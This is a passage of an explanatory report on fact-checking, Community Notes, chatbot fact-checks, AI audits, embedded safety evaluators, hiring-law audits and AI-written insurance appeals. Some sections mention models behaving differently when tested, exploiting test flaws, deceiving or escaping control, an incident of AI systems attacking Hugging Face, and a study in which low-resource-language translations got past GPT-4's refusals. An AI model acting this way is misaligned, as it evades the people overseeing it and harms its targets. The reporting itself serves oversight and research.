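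Organisations that lost platform money responded in different ways. The American site PolitiFact moved staff from its Meta project to a new section on health claims, according to iMEdD Lab. The Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, which had got most of its money from Meta, started working with the police on scams and with private companies (Francisco, 2026, *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*). Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing after it lost its income from Meta and TikTok, and a larger audience would not have prevented this.

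Meta still pays fact-checkers in other countries. The Oversight Board cites press reports that Meta renewed contracts for 2026 at lower rates. In September 2026 the company began testing user-written notes as a replacement in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, according to Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Fact-checkers in the region asked Meta to keep both fact-checking and the notes.

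### Notes by volunteers and by AI

Meta based its system on Community Notes, which the social network X has run since 2021. A volunteer writes a short note about a misleading post and links to a source. Other volunteers rate the note, and an algorithm publishes it only if enough people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. On Meta's platforms, notes can cover opinions and politicians' posts, which the old programme left out. But unlike a fact-checker's "false" rating under that programme, a note doesn't reduce a post's distribution.

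The rule that opponents must agree seems to keep quality high. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a study of X's notes about COVID-19 vaccines, 97% were entirely accurate. The rule also keeps many good notes from appearing. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. For 74% of those posts, X never displayed the notes. In another study, which ran to January 2025, X published only 8.3% of proposed notes, after an average of 26 hours. It is hardest to get a note on politically divisive claims, which are often the ones where a correction matters most.

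Notes and professional checks also cover different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Of these, 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its system is new and already labels twice as many American posts a day as the old programme did. Both findings can be true if volunteers mostly write notes on posts that fact-checkers don't cover. More notes would then be a poor replacement for the lost checks, unless the posts with notes do as much harm as those that fact-checkers covered.

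Another reason volunteers don't fully replace professionals is that they use the professionals' work. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that notes frequently rely on professional fact-checks. If Meta's cuts lead to fewer fact-checks, volunteers will have fewer sources to cite. The Oversight Board made this point in its March opinion, and in September it urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement. Meta had promised in its *Community Notes PAO* (2026) to consider the board's criteria for choosing countries, and had said it might delay the launch of notes in a country during elections.

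Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems propose notes, which people still have to rate. Miller and Baxter's team, which works for X's parent company, reports that the number of notes displayed each day has since grown by 86%. In June 2026, the company's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes displayed. When it and another writer both proposed notes on the same post, the AI was first 60% of the time. The AI writer still depends on users to point out suspicious posts. Even in the feed that requires the least evidence of doubt, the typical post was about three hours old when it appeared.

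Independent evidence on AI-written notes is also encouraging. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI notes helpful more often. X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.1%, against 18.0%), but the AI could not write about a post until enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually arrived later and got fewer ratings. Among raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

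These ratings measure whether people find a note helpful, and people can rate a note without checking that it is right. The AI notes also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where authoritative sources may be harder to find.

X doesn't pay the people who rate notes, so the supply of ratings also limits the system. A note needs about ten ratings to be published, and more than half of the notes still waiting for a decision have fewer. AI can write more notes at little cost, but people still have to rate them. X's AI writer therefore predicts which notes will succeed and deletes weak ones early. In June, it needed only 22% of all ratings to produce more than half of the displayed notes.

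### Asking a chatbot

People on X can also reply to a post and ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether it is true, and they usually get an answer within seconds. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and another AI service, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. The paper also studied 29,294 posts that users had questioned in early 2026. Only 3.3% of these posts displayed a Community Note, and Grok gave about 30 answers for every post with a note. *Asking Grok* (2026) also found little overlap between the posts people ask about and those that get notes.

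Of the questioned posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true. Other systems do little to help people who doubt a true claim. FactCheck.org drops a claim once the evidence supports it, and X cannot display a note that confirms a post. Only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts are "true" or "mostly true".

The best direct comparison of accuracy that Wack and Warren cite covers 188 posts. Verdicts from an older version of Grok matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the professionals' verdicts matched each other 59.3% of the time. By this measure Grok was about as good as a professional, but the test is weak because the professionals often disagreed with each other. In Wack and Warren's study, Perplexity's verdicts matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. That is reassuring, although two AI systems can make the same mistakes.

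Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, so a user who doubts an answer has to check it from scratch. The choice of chatbot can matter too. According to Jacobson, researchers from Kosovo put the same questions to three chatbots and found ChatGPT and China's DeepSeek more accurate than Russia's Alice, which also refused more questions and showed more political influence.

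Anyone can ask a chatbot about an unusual claim without waiting for a newsroom to think it important. But they have to doubt the claim first, and the answer often reaches few other people. The company can also stop offering the service for free. When Wack and Warren collected their data, anybody on X could get an answer from Grok, but the platform now restricts its replies to paying subscribers at busy times.

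AI companies can also use published fact-checks to answer questions, usually without paying for them. Only 2.9% of the organisations in the network's survey had a formal agreement with an AI company, and 62.8% didn't block AI companies from copying their websites. Chatbots spread fact-checkers' work to more people, but a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot has no need to visit the fact-checker's site, where she might have donated or seen an advertisement. The network's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, said in June that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business models.

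### Are fact-checkers biased?

Critics, especially on the American right, accuse fact-checkers of choosing their targets politically and helping platforms to censor speech. FactCheck.org says it spends equal time reviewing claims by Republicans and Democrats, in the same kinds of venues. Equal time doesn't guarantee equal numbers of critical articles, and it shouldn't if one party makes more false claims. Counting verdicts can't settle the dispute, because fact-checkers choose which claims to check. To settle it, fact-checkers of different political views would need to examine a random sample of each party's statements.

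Community Notes provide some indirect evidence. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) cites a study in which notes flagged Republicans more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation. A note needs support from people who usually disagree, so the political views of professional fact-checkers can't easily explain this result. But volunteers choose which posts to write about, and the Oversight Board cites research in which American volunteers tended to pick posts from the other side. If Democrats wrote more of the notes, Republicans could be flagged more often even if both parties posted the same number of falsehoods.

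The charge of censorship is partly about Meta, which showed a post to fewer people if fact-checkers rated it false. Fact-checkers didn't remove posts, but they knew their ratings would have this effect. Users could appeal against a rating, which made it possible to correct mistakes. Stremlau and colleagues describe research which found that the way European fact-checkers handled corrections depended more on each organisation's culture than on shared rules, and that standards bodies did not systematically supervise it. This is a fair criticism of fact-checkers, whatever their politics, because their job is to correct others.

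### Do corrections work?

Wack and Warren cite reviews and experiments in several countries in which corrections reduced people's belief in false claims. Warning labels also made people less likely to share the claims. These experiments only partly address the critics' question, because the researchers made sure that participants saw the correction. Outside an experiment, many people who see a false claim never see the correction.

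Evidence from X is closer to everyday conditions. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. The effect on total reposts depends on how early the note appears. If a post gets 90% of its reposts before a note appears, and the note halves the rest, the total falls by only 5%. In one study cited by the Oversight Board, notes took an average of 65.7 hours to appear. AI-written notes, which are faster, could therefore do more good than slower notes even if they were no more persuasive.

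Corrections can also have unwanted effects. In one experiment, labelling some false headlines made people more likely to believe the headlines without labels. In others, fact-checks and media literacy lessons reduced belief in falsehoods but also made true information seem less credible. People are already worse at recognising true news than false news, according to a review of 67 experimental articles that Wack and Warren cite.

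Publishing more confirmations might help, since some experiments suggest that they strengthen belief in accurate claims. But it would also leave less time for checking false claims, which is a serious problem for an organisation with five employees. Some volunteers on X already write confirmations. Wack and Warren's sample includes 2,981 notes confirming posts, but the platform could not display any of these notes.

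## Who can audit the AI systems themselves

Finding out how often a chatbot makes a particular mistake, or whether it does worse in Swahili than in English, requires an audit of the whole system. A fact-checker can't tell either from one wrong answer. Several kinds of people do these audits on very different terms, and the table gives the usual arrangement for each.

| Examiner | What they can see | Who pays | Who chooses them | Who can hold back findings |
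|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Potentially everything | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Commercial auditors | What the client provides | The client | The client | The client, unless a law requires publication |
| Non-profit evaluators | What the developer agrees to show | Mostly donors | The developer, by agreement | The developer, in part |
| Government institutes | What the developer agrees to show or a law requires | Taxpayers | The government | The government, and sometimes the developer |
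| Academics and journalists | What any customer can see, and public data | Universities, grants, readers | They choose their own subjects | Usually nobody outside their own institution |

A person who gets a wrong score from an AI system can't commission most of these audits. She can usually only try to interest an academic or a journalist, and they can see less of the system than other auditors can.

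A company that pays an auditor can hire a more lenient one next year. Outsiders may not notice, because few readers can tell a careful audit from a superficial one. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI, avoids part of this problem by taking no money from AI companies. Its funding comes mainly from donations, and it refuses those from employees of the leading developers. But it accepts free use of the companies' models, which is valuable because testing is expensive.

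### What each level of access reveals

Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times, or give it two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Such tests can reveal wrong answers and unequal treatment, but not what causes them, and the results may no longer hold if the company changes the model. They also work only for products the public can use. Mary Louis, for example, could not send SafeRent a thousand invented applicants to see how the scores changed.

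An auditor with records of real decisions can compare how a system treats different groups. If she also knows what happened afterwards, she can measure some of its errors, such as how many tenants with low scores paid their rent. She still won't know whether the applicants whom landlords turned away would have paid.

A developer can also let an auditor use models that the public never sees and read their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did this for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The reasoning may show that a model got the right answer for a bad reason, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test. An auditor who can also examine the model's internal calculations can look for reasons the text leaves out. With ordinary software, she would want the source code. An expert had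 to read the code of New York City's DNA program to discover that it was dropping data.

Some faults lie outside the software. naviHealth's internal documents reportedly included a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of nH Predict's forecasts, and no test of the program could have revealed that target.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about advanced AI. Until recently, outside testers often got a model shortly before its public release, by which time the developer's staff might have been using it for a long time. Testing the model also reveals little about whether the company monitors it properly, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo thinks such testing could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because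 the problem arose much earlier in development. The argument may still be right, but Apollo has an interest in it because it does the deeper kind of testing itself.

Other evidence is sometimes more useful to an auditor than the deepest access to a system. For example, an auditor checking whether a tenant-screening score misjudges people with housing vouchers would learn more from rent records than from source code.

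### What testing costs

Testing AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, is expensive because the auditor pays for every step. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compares agents on tasks such as coding, web browsing and customer service. Running nine models through nine sets of tasks for the leaderboard cost about $40,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

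That money paid for one run of each combination, which is a weak test of reliability. In another evaluation cited in the article, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Princeton has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability.

PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 to run on each agent. Testing six models three times each would cost more than $150,000. New models can also cost more to test than old ones. The Decoder reported that running Artificial Analysis's popular set of tests cost $9,940 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, compared with $4,970 for the company's Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5.

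About three quarters of the fact-checking organisations in the 2025 survey had budgets under $500,000, so a $320,000 evaluation would take most of their annual budget. Running a single test once can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. Training a leading model costs $50–100 million, according to the same article, so $320,000 would be less than 1% of what the developer spends on training.

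Simpler audits are much cheaper. Researchers have cut one test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. The known shortcuts for auditing agents reduce the cost by a factor of 3.5 at most. Auditors could also save money by sharing their results. A developer, a university, an audit firm and a journalist may each pay for nearly the same test, and often publish only a final score that the next team can't build on.

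The EU's AI Act will require a conformity assessment to check that a high-risk system meets the Act's rules. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that the supplier of a typical system worth about €170,000 would pay €6,000–7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000–7,500 for verification. A bank or a software company can easily afford this. But companies that sell hiring and credit-scoring systems can generally carry out the assessment themselves.

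### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. The company is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

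METR's six-member team uses Anthropic's equipment and offices. Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR worked on weaker terms for an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted that review, but did neither.

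With better access, METR learned much more than it could publish. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

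METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing secrets that might help competitors move faster. METR's agreement let it reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

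The work took about half a year of one person's time. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, that is roughly $160,000, which METR had to cover itself because it took no payment from Anthropic. A small charity could not easily afford this, even if Anthropic gave it access.

Readers still have to take much of METR's estimate on trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was expressing a personal view, argues that experts' private judgement is a poor basis for safety standards. Companies seldom make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Even with full access, an auditor may therefore be unable to give a clear answer about a system's safety.

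Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, lacks independence and has no power that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Such ties could disqualify a financial auditor. Even so, METR's report drew attention to the missing evidence and added to public concern about how fast Anthropic was moving. The objection about power is harder to answer, because a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also send them away.

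OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine efforts to control them. They may publicly explain the limits of their work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

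In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for their work. It can see the report in advance and request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may say publicly whether the restrictions affected its conclusions and which requests for access OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted version.

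One restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. If Apollo is right that some of the worst problems arise before release, the public will not read about them in this report.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that there are no industry standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat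 Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but thinks they fall short of what Altman promised.

These evaluators mainly investigate whether advanced models deceive people or escape control. Their findings could matter to everyone, rich or poor. Their job isn't to measure how often a chatbot misinforms people about their benefits, and their agreements don't cover programs that score tenants or predict how long a patient needs care.

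### Why developers limit access

An evaluator with access to a secret model is another target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) described two near-misses. Attackers stole a key that gave them free use of public models, and others later probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes that they got nothing sensitive. In February, METR (2026) explained that it tells only the researchers directly involved about its most secret projects, which they refer to by codename. OpenAI reduces the risk by requiring assessors to work on OpenAI's premises and devices. Because these precautions make access safer, the threat of theft is a better argument for controlling access carefully than for refusing it.

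Commercial secrets are a more difficult problem, because keeping them can serve both the developer and the public. Anthropic argues that some information about its models could help malicious people, and that other details are commercially sensitive. Its reason for redacting METR's report covers both concerns, because a discovery that speeds up research could help competitors and also make AI more dangerous. But outsiders can't tell how much of a redaction protects the public rather than the company.

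One solution is to let somebody else decide, as EU law does when a credit bureau claims a trade secret. Under Transluce's agreement, a dispute over redactions goes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. That is more independent than letting the manager whose work is under review decide, but everyone who decides still belongs to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it.

Privacy matters most for audits of everyday errors. To find out how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice, an auditor would ideally read real conversations, but patients who described their symptoms to a chatbot did not agree to that. Transluce will get transcripts from OpenAI's training and evaluation runs, which may raise fewer privacy concerns but are less useful for learning what happens to ordinary users. A developer could remove names and let auditors read a sample of real conversations in a secure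 room, but medical details can still identify a person. It could also ask users for permission, but those who agree may not be typical.

### New York City's hiring law

Governments can also require audits. New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may use such software only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

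The auditor compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, using

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law requires the employer to get an audit, not to achieve any particular ratio. The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy. A tool that picked candidates at random would have a ratio near 1 but be useless for judging them.

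Many tools score candidates instead of selecting or rejecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The auditor finds no difference between the groups. But if the employer interviews only the top ten, and nine of them are men, a man is nine times as likely as a woman to get an interview.

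The rules leave much of the method to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and whether to examine the software alone or the whole hiring process. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm sells software for these audits, report further problems with the data and with which groups the audits cover.

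*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months, in a city with many thousands of employers. The count doesn't show how many employers broke the law, because they decide for themselves whether their tool falls under it, and some don't use one. Even without enforcement, the law led a few employers to stop using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It isn't clear whether people treated those employers' applicants more fairly than the software had.

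In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June of that year. City officials had found one possible violation among 32 companies, but state auditors found 17 among the same companies (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants to such an employer don't know that software screened them, so they don't know they have grounds to complain.

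The penalties are large enough to matter if the city imposes them. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets fines of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. An employer that used a tool without an audit on 250 working days could owe about $375,000. If an audit cost $20,000 (an invented figure), skipping it would save money on average if the chance of getting caught was below about 5%. Better detection would change that calculation more than a stricter audit that employers can ignore.

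The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In Illinois, by contrast, the state's human rights law has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). That makes the employer responsible for the result, whether or not anyone has audited the tool.

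### Researchers' access to platform data in Europe

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets academics and other researchers examine internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines without the company's consent. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which decides whether they qualify. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and make their results freely available. If a platform objects that a request would endanger security or trade secrets, it must propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides.

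This gives the researcher a right to the data that the company can't revoke, which METR and Transluce lack. It doesn't give her any money, and she has to show that she can keep the data secure, which is easier at a large university with its own lawyers and data centre than at a small charity. The platforms must also undergo regular audits, but they choose and pay the auditors themselves.

The detailed rules for internal data took effect only on 29 October 2025. A simpler right to data already public on the platforms has produced more visible results. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made this data too burdensome for researchers to obtain. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. In those cases, the researchers had a regulator to enforce their right and didn't have to pay for a lawsuit.

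Article 40 covers AI systems that recommend or moderate posts on those platforms. It doesn't help researchers study an insurer's software or a tenant-screening score. The research must also concern risks within the EU, so a team studying only how a platform treats its users in Kenya couldn't rely on it.

### Poorer countries and less common languages

Developers have weaker commercial reasons to check a language whose speakers bring in little revenue, even if mistakes in that language are common. For outsiders, an evaluation that costs $40,000 in English would cost $800,000 in 20 languages, plus the cost of paying native speakers to translate the tasks and judge the answers. Automatic translation is cheaper, but its mistakes can look like mistakes by the model being tested.

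Testing a model only in English can miss serious faults that appear in other languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach took harmful requests that GPT-4 almost always refused in English and translated them into languages with little online text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got a harmful answer. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this figure may not hold for current ones.

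Government support for deep access is also concentrated in rich places. The public bodies that METR lists as partners are in the United States, Britain and the European Union. A government agency elsewhere may depend on audits that did not cover its country's main language or the way citizens there use the system.

People in smaller or poorer countries can still do useful audits through public interfaces. The Kosovan researchers who compared three chatbots needed no special access. A hospital could ask a chatbot 100 common medical questions in a local language and have its doctors mark the answers, which would take them ten hours at six minutes an answer. They could then warn patients about the mistakes, but correcting the model would be up to the developer.

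## Whether AI makes checking cheaper for everyone

A patient can give an AI model her denial letter and insurance policy, ask whether the policy supports the denial, and have a draft appeal within minutes. She can get the same help with a lease, a credit report or a demand to repay benefits. That help used to come from a lawyer, a billing office or a friend who knew the system, and many people have none of these.

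The savings could change who contests a loss. In the earlier example, a claimant whose time was worth $20 an hour gave up on a $500 claim because a challenge would have taken 12 hours and had a 40% chance of success. Suppose software cuts the work to two hours without changing her chances. The table shows the smallest loss worth contesting.

| Value of an hour | 12 hours, no tool | 2 hours, free tool | 2 hours, $50 tool |
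|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $300 | $50 | $175 |
| $20 | $600 | $100 | $225 |
| $100 | $3,000 | $500 | $625 |

With either tool, it is worthwhile for the claimant earning $20 an hour to dispute $412, the typical unpaid amount for low-income patients in the study of preventive care. A small fee affects the lowest-paid person most. It more than triples the smallest amount worth disputing for her, but raises it by only a quarter for the person earning $100 an hour.

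### Software that writes insurance appeals

Claimable, an American company founded in 2023, sells patients appeals against insurance denials. According to its chief AI officer, Veigulis, in *Revealed*, the patient answers questions and uploads her paperwork, and the software compares her case with medical studies, laws and past appeals. A language model drafts a letter, other AI models check it for mistakes, and the patient can flag anything that seems wrong. Claimable then sends the letter by fax and post, asking for a decision within 72 hours if the case is urgent. Sometimes it also writes to executives, politicians and journalists, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. To prevent invented facts, the company restricts the software to a chosen set of sources. In April 2026, the service covered only 28 conditions and 90 treatments.

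Bryan Kopsick, a golf caddie, has taken the drug Remicade for Crohn's disease since he was 12. In January 2026 his new insurer wanted him to try something cheaper, according to Bloomberg's *Mark Cuban-Backed Startup Uses AI to Fight Denied Health Claims* (2026). He sent an AI-written appeal, and the insurer reversed its denial the same day, which PYMNTS calls a rare outcome.

Claimable charged $39.95 plus shipping when it launched. PYMNTS lists the price as $50, while a more recent list by Unell (2026), in *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, puts it at about $40. The list also includes Fight Health Insurance, which writes appeals for free, and two services that check medical bills for errors, one for $79 and the other for $129. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit in North Carolina, writes free appeals based on the patient's denial letter, insurance policy and medical research. It sends copies to state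 regulators so they can spot patterns.

Patients need to know the insurer's reasons to answer them in an appeal. ProPublica's *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim* is a free tool that writes a request for the claim file, which can include case notes and recordings of phone calls. Some patients have won by finding a call in which the insurer's staff introduced a mistake, which no language model could have found in the denial letter.

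### How well the letters work

The published success rates come from the developers. Claimable once reported overturning more than 85% of denials across hundreds of appeals, according to IBTimes UK's *Claimable*, but by April 2026 it reported about 75%. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often similar patients win on their own. Medicare Advantage patients won more than 80% of their appeals in 2023, mostly before such tools existed. Claimable also chooses which conditions to cover, and people with strong cases are probably more willing to pay $40 or $50.

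Even a single success can be hard to attribute to AI. iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025) describes a patient, Reisen, whose insurer approved her medication on her third appeal, after Counterforce's software had written an 11-page letter. The insurer said that a reviewer had overlooked her ADHD diagnosis and that AI did not influence the final decision. The letter may have led someone to reread the file, but a third appeal without it might have done the same.

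Independent researchers have tested the quality of AI-written letters, but mostly for prior authorization requests, which come before a denial. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) tested three models on 45 invented cases each. All three averaged over 97% on a scale covering medical accuracy, argument and structure, but their letters were much weaker on administrative details. None of GPT-4o's letters had billing codes, and only about half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. Only 12 of the 135 letters stated how long the approval should last.

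*Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 29 letters that ChatGPT-5 wrote about kidney drugs. The medical reasoning was strong in 26, and only one contained a false statement. But six had a wrong or inconsistent diagnosis code, usually because the model got the stage of the disease wrong. Both studies used tidy cases and models that newer ones have since surpassed, and neither measured whether insurers approved the requests.

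The missing details matter because many denials are about paperwork. A clinic has the right codes in its records and can add them to an AI draft, but a patient may not know that a code is missing.

Mathew Evins, a public relations executive in Florida, learned 48 hours before back surgery that his insurer would not cover it. An appeal with his doctor and a letter he wrote with a chatbot both failed. He then turned to Sheer Health, whose app answers questions for free and whose staff handle disputes for a fee. The company found a coding error in his medical records and dealt with the insurer, which approved the surgery about three weeks later. In Stateline's *AI vs. AI*, which reports the case, the Harvard law professor Carmel Shachar warns that an impressive letter may get the medicine wrong without the patient noticing. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) adds that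 poor letter generators do the most harm to the most vulnerable, since accuracy matters most when a case is dire or a reviewer might miss something.

Who benefits may also depend on who besides the patient pays. Claimable has signed deals with four drugmakers, which gain a sale whenever an insurer agrees to cover their product. One of its early investors told Bloomberg that selling only to patients doesn't work at scale. A drugmaker has good reason to pay for an appeal over a drug that costs tens of thousands of dollars a year, but nobody has a similar reason to pay for one over a $412 screening bill, so free tools remain important for small claims like that.

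### Proofs that anyone can check

Mathematics is an example of how cheap checking can become. An ordinary proof skips steps that an expert reader can fill in. To use the proof checker Lean, a person or an AI model writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The software is free, and it gives the same result whether a famous professor or an unknown amateur submits the proof.

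In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with computer-checkable proof code. A student can check those proofs without understanding them. Experts have to read the other 400 or so manuscripts, unless a person or another AI model translates the proofs into code that a computer can check.

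Lean can check that the code proves the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the claim in the paper's title. If a definition accidentally describes an object that cannot exist, every claim about all such objects is true but useless. So someone who knows the subject still has to read the statement and its definitions, although these are usually far shorter than the proof.

Experts also have to decide which correct results matter and how they fit together. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited each author to five submissions and required a video of an author explaining the work. The conference's public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November,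 up from about 800 at each of the two previous conferences.

In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that other fields will follow mathematics and that documents will come with a checklist of properties that several AI models have verified, such as whether a legal memo's citations are accurate or an insurance decision is consistent with close precedents. Someone without credentials could then show that her work is good. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* also borrows from Lean, where mathematicians divide a long theorem into a graph of small claims that non-experts can help to check. It proposes a similar graph of claims, evidence and assumptions for scientific papers, but acknowledges that outside mathematics this would make work easier to inspect without providing certainty.

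Software could check parts of some consequential outputs almost as firmly as a proof checker checks a proof. A Robodebt recipient with her payslips could have asked a model to recalculate her benefits, which would have shown that the government had averaged her income. But a proof checker can't determine whether an operation is "medically necessary", because the answer depends on judgement and on facts about the patient. Even a correct answer doesn't oblige the insurer to pay. Mathematicians accept Lean's results because any of them can rerun the check, whereas a patient has to persuade a reviewer who works for the insurer.

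### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Without a proof checker, a person can ask a second AI model to check the first. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 wrong denials, and each of two AI checkers misses 10% of errors. The first misses 100. If the second's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it catches 90 of those and leaves 10. If it misses half of what the first missed, 50 remain. In general, for two checkers that each miss a share m of errors,

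share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. In the second case above, r is about 0.44.

The second checker still halves the number of missed errors, so it is worth using if it costs a few cents. But when two models agree that a patient's denial was correct, she may treat this as much stronger evidence than it is. Catalini and colleagues call the result "false confidence" and worry that firms will use it as a shortcut when human checking is too expensive.

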